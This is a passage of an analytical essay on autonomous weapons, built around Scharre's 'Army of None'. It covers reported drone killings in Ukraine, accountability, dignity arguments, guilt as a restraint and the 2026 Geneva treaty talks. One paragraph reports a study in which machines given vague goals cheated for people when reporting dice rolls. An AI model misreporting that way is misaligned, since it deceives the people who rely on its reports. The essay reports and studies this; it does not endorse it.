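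Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the final moments before anyone fires. The abstract of his article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), describes targeting as a cycle in which people and software interact at many earlier stages. This fits Scharre's view that the law applies to people's decisions, but it means examining many more people and decisions.

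### Two attacks in Ukraine

In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported on a Ukrainian drone test near Bakhmut two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones as "set to destroy anything in a given area". Ten drones cut their communications link, searched with their own software and attacked without any further human decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the drones killed at least two soldiers.

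The account comes only from the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv hasn't confirmed it, and Ukraine officially prohibits the use of AI in the last stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). If Kokhanovskyy is right, the drones selected which men to attack in an area that people had chosen. He said of the area that "we know everything will be dead". On Scharre's reading, that could satisfy the rule of distinction if the people who launched the drones had good grounds to believe that only Russian soldiers were there. It is much harder to reconcile with the rule on surrender, and nothing in Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the drones would have spared a wounded man.

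The second attack killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026) had reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia was deploying an autonomous version of its Molniya drone around the city in large numbers. The *New York Times* published an investigation of the deaths in August.

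Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists the evidence that no operator was steering. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. The files on them were unencrypted, so investigators could read them, and they contained images of the terrain and code showing what the drones were meant to recognise. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral, but the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

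Operators apparently sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached a tank. The investigators describe a steering failure, so neither the operators nor the software seems to have selected the three people who died.

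The attack is therefore poor evidence about whether software can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. But it does show that aiming at objects in a city doesn't keep people safe. The main legal question is whether the petrol station was a military target and whether the expected harm to people around it was acceptable. The Russians who chose the station should answer that, just as they would have had to if they had used an artillery shell.

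Meduza reports that until recently both armies used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already picked. The newer drones use cheap hardware to recognise categories of object, such as propane tanks. None of these accounts includes error rates. A propane tank is also much easier to recognise than an off-duty policeman in Diyala, so Scharre's doubts about weapons that hunt people still apply to the drones known to be flying, even though AI in general has advanced beyond his forecast.

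### The accountability gap

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon to kill the people of a village deliberately has committed a war crime. The case is less clear if the commander sent the weapon to destroy tanks and it killed the villagers instead. Bonnie Docherty, who teaches at Harvard Law School and works for Human Rights Watch, told Scharre that holding the commander or operator responsible would then be neither fair nor legally workable. Punishing the robot would be senseless, and the law generally shields arms manufacturers from lawsuits over what happens in war, so nobody would answer for the deaths. Docherty objects because victims and their families deserve justice and because the prospect of punishment makes people more careful.

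Sparrow had made a more philosophical version of the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that people can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he argues that autonomous weapons fail this condition. The programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose badly, and the more it decides for itself, the less its choices are theirs. The commander didn't make the choice either, and the machine, which did, can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

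Scharre replies that the accountability gap opens only when a weapon does something unexpected, since a person who launches a weapon that works as intended is accountable for the result. He also thinks that human error already causes the same gap. People were in control when the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, but the shootdown was a mistake, not a crime, and nobody was charged. In 1996 the United States paid $61.8 million to settle Iran's case, without admitting fault. Keeping a person in the loop so that there is someone to blame doesn't help if that person makes an honest mistake. The laws of war don't require an individual culprit for every death, and states remain responsible for what their armed forces do. Charles Dunlap, a former Air Force lawyer, says that people who dislike this are objecting to criminal law rather than to autonomous weapons.

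This answers Docherty well but Sparrow less completely. After the *Vincennes* disaster, investigators could ask the captain why he had fired at that aircraft, and they could have blamed him if his reasons had been careless. When a machine has selected the target, they can only ask why someone launched it. That may be enough if the weapon's behaviour is well understood, because launching it is then much like firing artillery with a known risk of missing. The answer becomes less convincing as the weapon's choices get harder to predict. Sparrow was writing about machines whose decisions would in some real sense be their own, and a drone looking for propane tanks is not close to being such a machine.

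Scharre concedes that people who don't expect to answer for a weapon's mistakes may become careless and launch it in places where nobody has shown that it works. The vague rule on precautions would make this easier. He suggests that armies might need to design the controls and training so that operators regard the weapon's actions as their own responsibility.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the law needs changing. International criminal law requires intent connected with a particular attack, so he expects that prosecutors would rarely win a conviction against a commander whose weapon killed unforeseeably while out of contact. He writes that the Zaporizhzhia operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected the petrol station. His argument is stronger for a weapon searching a large area, and strongest when nobody can reconstruct what its sensors detected. Small Wars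 Journal similarly notes that a drone with no data link may leave no operator's log or video, which makes an unlawful attack easier to deny.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, takes the opposite view and attributes any accountability gap to the choices of institutions. A commander must be able to foresee roughly what a weapon will do. If nobody can, using it is wrong, and those who authorised it are to blame. The commander therefore cannot use unpredictability as an excuse, which answers the simplest argument for a gap. Filler also expects that software could record a decision better than human memory does. The Zaporizhzhia computers partly support this, because investigators learned from them what the drones were built to attack, though that does not show what a drone detected just before it exploded.

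Filler compares the commander to a ship's captain who loses her command after a collision, even though she was asleep. But losing a command is a professional penalty, and Docherty and Castellanos-Jankiewicz are mostly worried about criminal convictions and justice for victims. A military that took Filler's advice could close much of the accountability gap within its own ranks and still leave the families in Zaporizhzhia without a trial. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, from Ethics & International Affairs, Elke Schwarz agrees that humans remain responsible, but she would rather ask whether these weapons are leading to a more violent future than how to make them comply with the law.

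### The public conscience

Some campaigners rely on the Martens Clause, which protects people in cases the written law doesn't cover by appealing to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". Scharre calls it "a thin reed to lean on", because nobody has ever used it to ban a weapon and lawyers disagree about whether it is an independent rule. The public conscience is also hard to determine. In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55 percent of respondents opposed the trend towards completely autonomous weapons and 26 percent favoured it, with stronger opposition among serving soldiers and veterans. Horowitz got a similar result in 2016 when he asked without giving any context, with 48 percent against and 38 percent in favour. When he told respondents that the weapons were more effective and would help protect friendly troops, support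 rose to 60 percent and opposition fell to 27 percent. An Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, found 62 percent opposed and 21 percent in favour across 28 countries. It covered more people in more places, but it doesn't refute Horowitz's finding that the answer depends on what people believe the weapons would do. Asaro doesn't think any poll should decide the matter, because he thinks conscience has a moral content that opinion lacks and that a society discovers it through debate, scholarship, art and collective action.

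## Human dignity, the moral burden of killing, and where Scharre comes down

Peter Asaro objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds of human dignity, an objection that could not be answered with casualty figures. He told Scharre that only a human should decide to kill another human. Scharre discusses this objection at length in *Soulless Killers*, the chapter of *Army of None* on morality. He rejects most of it, but keeps a related concern about what happens to the people who do the killing.

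### The case from dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. His 2013 call for national moratoria on developing autonomous weapons helped start the international debate. He argues that programmers write a weapon's rules long before it is used against anyone and can't foresee everything that might matter about a particular person in a particular place. In his view, a decision to kill based on those rules isn't properly informed, so the killing is arbitrary and violates the right to life.

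Better engineering could weaken this argument. The argument also applies to much of what armies already do, since an officer writing rules of engagement can't foresee everything either, and a gunner shelling a ridge knows nothing about the individual men on it.

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Rob Sparrow bases his version of the argument on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people who try to kill each other in war still have a relationship, and that an attacker has to treat the enemy as a person even while attacking him. A soldier who shoots at a man has at least recognised that a man is there and decided to kill him. When an autonomous weapon selects the man, Sparrow thinks nobody has done this, and the army that sent the weapon has failed to respect him. This objection would hold however well the weapon performed, even if using it led to fewer deaths.

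### What Scharre and Anderson reply

Scharre finds the objection "almost bizarre" from the point of view of a soldier on the battlefield. No tradition of war gives combatants a right to a dignified death, and there is no dignity in being shot by a machine gun, going down with a ship or being hacked with a sword. Autonomous weapons would kill in the same ways as other weapons, and a victim's family might have no way of finding out whether a person or a machine had selected him. Scharre adds that when killing in war is personal, it is often because the killers hate their victims, as in Rwanda and Cambodia. He doubts that a family would find this more comforting than a machine's calculation.

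Kenneth Anderson objects to the dignity argument because, if an autonomous weapon really would do less harm, an army that refuses to use it lets people die for an abstract principle. He imagines the army explaining this to one of the dead and ending with "Hope you like your human dignity." Heyns acknowledged the difficulty, telling Scharre that people who want a ban must ask themselves whether dignity matters enough to give up an instrument that saves lives, and that he didn't know the answer.

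Scharre's point about what the victim can tell doesn't answer Sparrow's argument, because a person can be wronged without ever finding out. A judge who decides a sentence by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even if the defendant deserved that sentence and never learns how the judge chose it. Listing the horrors of ordinary war doesn't answer the argument either, because Sparrow doesn't claim that those deaths are dignified.

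Another of Scharre's examples does more damage. A sailor launches a cruise missile at coordinates that somebody else took from satellite intelligence, and nobody involved has ever set foot in the country. If that sailor respects the people he kills, it is hard to see why an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against the soldiers in a valley doesn't. Both have decided to kill enemy soldiers in a certain place, and neither may know much about who they are. Sparrow accepts that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as it does with the treatment of corpses. It's a sensible concession, but it means that autonomous weapons might be disrespectful largely because people see them that way, and people could stop. (It would also give a treaty something to do, because treaties can help to fix conventions.)

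Anderson's reply works against anyone willing to weigh dignity against lives, as Heyns was, but it won't persuade Asaro, who isn't. Scharre doesn't try to settle that disagreement, writing that deontological arguments "either resonate with people or don't".

### The life-support machine and the singing goatherd

Scharre once attended a workshop in New York where philosophers, engineers, artists and science fiction writers discussed an imaginary algorithm for patients in a vegetative state. It would use the chance of recovery, the cost of care, the effect on the family and the value of the patient's life to calculate whether ending life support would do the most good overall. The algorithm might be valuable for advising the family, but everyone, including Scharre, recoiled at the idea of connecting it directly to the life-support machine so that it could end treatment by itself. Scharre accepts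 that the outcome might be no worse and that the family would escape a terrible decision. But he thinks people want to know that someone has weighed a life before ending it, and he feels that he ought to carry the responsibility himself if the patient were someone he loved.

Soldiers rarely love the people they shoot at, so the example applies better to families than to war. Scharre gives one closer to war, from a different patrol in Afghanistan. He and two other Rangers were resting on a summit when a young man with a few goats came towards them and dropped out of sight below. Enemy scouts often posed as herders, and insurgents had ambushed other small patrols by pretending to be civilians until they were close enough to shoot. Scharre crept along the rocks with his sniper rifle and found the man about seventy-five metres away, crouching with his back turned and his hands hidden. He was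 talking, perhaps into a radio. Scharre worked out where he would have to aim. Then he realised that the man was singing, either to the goats or to himself. Scharre watched a little longer and went back to his friends. Nobody did anything wrong, and the man never knew Scharre was there, but this is the moment from his four combat tours that keeps coming back to him.

A machine might well have got this right too, since Arkin's ethical governor needs a confident identification before it permits a shot, and nothing about the goatherd would have supplied one. So the story illustrates Scharre's fear that no one will feel the gravity of deciding whether to kill before the decision is made, but it isn't evidence that people decide better than machines.

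He also thinks that such decisions define the military profession. Officers make judgement calls with poor information and conflicting values, and he asks what becomes of the profession if engineers and lawyers settle those calls in advance. Some senior officers shared this worry. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2016 that absolving humans of the decision to inflict violence was "a fairly bright line that we're not willing to cross", although the policy that Scharre helped to write does not prohibit this.

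Scharre argues on moral grounds that a person should carry the burden of killing, because people who hand it to machines become worse moral agents. He thinks it would reflect badly on a country if it killed in war and nobody slept uneasily afterwards, even if the machines had made no mistakes. This puts him closer to Sparrow than his impatience with dignity might suggest. Both care about the attitude of the people doing the killing, but Sparrow thinks a bad attitude wrongs the target, while Scharre thinks it damages the killers and their society.

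### Whether guilt restrains killing

Scharre also has a practical reason, which is that guilt makes people kill less. If it does, comparing the error rates of robots and soldiers isn't enough, because people who feel less responsible may order more attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers carry out 100 attacks and mistakenly kill one civilian in 10 percent of them, so ten civilians die. Autonomous weapons make that mistake only 5 percent of the time, but commanders find them so easy to use that they order 300 attacks. Now fifteen civilians die. With half the error rate, the weapons save civilians only if the number of attacks less than doubles. (Even this sum leaves out the length of the war. General Sherman, who laid waste to much of the American South in 1864, believed that a crueller war would end sooner.)

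For evidence, Scharre relies heavily on Dave Grossman, an Army psychologist who argued in *On Killing* that people have an innate resistance to killing, which weakens with distance and when several people share the responsibility. Grossman drew on S. L. A. Marshall's disputed interviews and compared riflemen, of whom 15 to 20 percent reportedly fired, with machine-gun crews, nearly all of whom did. His explanation is that each man in a crew could tell himself he was only feeding in the ammunition or aiming where the spotter pointed. The Army later trained recruits on pop-up targets shaped like people, and by Vietnam the firing rate had supposedly reached 90 to 95 percent.

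Historians have good reason to distrust Marshall's figure. Roger Spiller, in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988), found no sign that Marshall had collected the statistics. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no such calculations, and an officer who accompanied him to many of the interviews couldn't recall him asking who had fired. Without a reliable starting point, the reported rise in firing rates by Vietnam means little. Scharre repeats the numbers without mentioning the dispute. Some soldiers are clearly reluctant to kill, but Marshall's work doesn't show how many, or how much difference a machine would make.

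Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who ran a laboratory at Duke University on how people work with automation, is a better witness. In 2004 she wrote that automation can create a "moral buffer" between people and their actions, partly because people unconsciously treat computers as moral agents. She criticised a planning tool for missile strikes that used a cheerful cartoon dog from Microsoft Excel to communicate with its operator. She also thought the Army's Patriot air-defence system should have required a person to act before each shot, and that running it in a supervised autonomous mode may have contributed to its shooting down an American F-18 in 2003. Her diagnosis is plausible and she knows the machinery, but it isn't a measurement, and a person was in the loop when a Patriot first shot down a friendly aircraft. Cummings did run an experiment in which pedestrians walked carelessly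 in front of a van they wrongly believed was driving itself. It shows that people take more risks when they trust a machine, though these pedestrians were risking their own lives rather than other people's.

Later experiments address the question more directly. For *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators deciding whether to attack when bystanders might die. An AI adviser, aggressive in some rounds and cautious in others, influenced their decisions, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either kind of adviser. However, an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in the morally difficult cases.

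While the cadets' machine only gave advice, Köbis and colleagues let machines act on people's behalf in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). People who reported die rolls themselves for money were nearly always honest, but most people cheated if they could give a machine a vague goal and let it report for them. The loosest instructions produced the most cheating. Cheating at dice is very different from killing, but an officer who sends a weapon to clear a valley also sets a goal and leaves the details to a machine.

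History also offers mixed evidence on whether the moral burden of killing restrains people. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020), Scharre pointed out that some security forces in the Eastern Bloc refused to fire on their fellow citizens at the end of the Cold War, and that autonomous weapons could remove this check on dictators. He added that Chinese troops at Tiananmen Square did fire. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ended the war against Iraq early after images appeared of American aircraft bombing retreating troops. Scharre contrasts Sherman, who said he was sick of war, with Curtis LeMay, the general who burned Japan's cities and said that killing Japanese "didn't bother me very much". The two men did feel differently about killing, but Sherman had still waged total war, so his pain is poor evidence that guilt restrains generals.

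Scharre goes too far when he calls the moral pain of killing "the only check on the worst horrors of war". In his own chapter on policy, he credits fear of retaliation with much of the restraint that states have shown. The more modest claim, that people who feel less responsible will kill somewhat more, is probably true. But nobody has measured the effect in war, and whether it would outweigh a lower error rate depends on how large it is.

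### What the burden costs soldiers

Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for the lasting trauma of people who have seen or done things that offend their sense of right and wrong, even if they were never in danger. It can lead to depression, substance abuse, broken families and suicide. Distance doesn't necessarily prevent it. Drone crews may watch a man for weeks before they kill him, then see his relatives collect the body. If machines selected the targets, fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury, and a strict consequentialist has to count that in the machines' favour.

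Scharre acknowledged this cost in the book and made the point more forcefully in 2020. He told the podcast's host, Lucas Perry, that anyone who wants people to remain responsible for killing is choosing trauma for the small part of the population that does the fighting. He often heard philosophers say that people who wage war should have "skin in the game", but rarely heard it from anyone who'd had any. When Perry pressed him on whether such experiences make veterans less willing to go to war again, he said he didn't know. His moral reason can still hold despite that uncertainty, but it then means that soldiers should suffer partly so that the rest of the country won't become callous.

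### Four ways to limit the weapons

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon could feel as responsible for the deaths as one who picks each target. Scharre says the problem is how autonomous targeting may change people's feelings about killing, not the targeting itself. His ethics therefore don't lead directly to a ban, and in his chapter on policy he asks which restrictions states would actually follow. Judging by earlier attempts to restrict weapons, he thinks a restriction can work only if it draws a simple line that everybody understands, the weapon's horror outweighs its military value, and states can see whether others are complying.

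By that standard, he expects a ban on all fully autonomous weapons to fail. States could distinguish mobile robots from defences like Aegis, which stay in one place or sit on a crewed vehicle, but separating the Harpy from an advanced missile would be much harder. Few people are shocked by a weapon that hunts radars, and such a weapon could be very useful when an enemy is jamming communications. Nobody could check compliance either, since a software patch might be enough to let a robot attack without waiting for permission. He expects states to make that change quickly once a war starts.

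Scharre thought a ban on autonomous weapons that target people was more feasible. States wouldn't have to make exceptions for homing missiles and missile defences, because those attack objects. People also have good reason to find these weapons more frightening, since a crew can climb out of a tank that a faulty weapon is attacking, but a person "can't stop being human". Scharre also thought armies would give up little. The extra half-second a person needs to approve a shot hardly matters against infantry, and he expected armies without communications early in a war to be hunting radars, missile launchers and ships rather than people.

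The war in Ukraine has undermined that last argument. Both sides jam each other's drones and use drones to hunt individual soldiers, so a drone that can finish an attack without a radio link, like those reportedly used near Bakhmut, is valuable. The case for this ban now depends more on the horror of the weapons and less on their lack of military value than it did in 2018, which by Scharre's test makes the ban harder to keep.

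He also sees merit in non-binding "rules of the road" for robots that meet during a crisis, such as firing only if fired upon and limiting any return fire. He expects these rules to collapse in a full-scale war, but their purpose is to stop a clash between patrolling machines from starting one.

His remaining proposal is for states to adopt his reading of the laws of war as a general principle of human judgement. A person would have to know enough about each attack to judge it lawful, and the weapon's freedom would have limits. The principle wouldn't specify which weapons states should give up, but proportionality is vague too, and Scharre still thinks it useful. In 2020 he said it was better to start from the human role than to draw lines around technology that keeps changing. The principle fits his ethics better than the other options, though not completely, because as he words it the person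 has to judge only whether the attack is lawful, and on his reading shooting the girl with the goats would have been lawful.

Scharre and Arkin found some common ground in 2019, when they wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which they called a roadmapping exercise, with five other experts, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wants a treaty. They proposed a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions. They also wanted principles for human involvement, measures against accidental escalation and proliferation, and research on reducing harm to civilians. *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), an article introducing the plan, accepts Arkin's point that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war. The plan combines the moratorium Arkin already favoured with the distinction between targeting people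 and targeting objects, which Scharre thought states might respect.

### Geneva, November 2026

In 2020 Scharre said he would struggle to name a military programme clearly aimed at building fully autonomous weapons. His 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article on how to limit the threat from such weapons, *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, opens with a Ukrainian company's claim to have fielded one, a drone called the Saker Scout.

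He had predicted in the book that a ban would almost certainly not pass in the UN weapons convention, which decides by consensus. He listed twenty-two supporters of a ban, none a major military power, and suspected that most mainly wanted to constrain stronger countries. He also thought they might be misjudging their interests, because a weapon that hunts for targets by itself is easier to build than a radio link that resists jamming, so autonomy could help weaker armies. By the convention's review conference in November 2026, the demand for rules had spread well beyond that group. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), although such an instrument needn't be a total ban.

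A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the decision required consensus, and Russian and American delegates weakened the text throughout the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open.

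Løvold, who plainly wants a treaty, thinks its supporters will now have to pursue it elsewhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the mandate to begin drafting a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The 128 member states plan to spend two years on the work, according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026). Their draft will also need consensus, so Russia or the United States could still veto binding rules.
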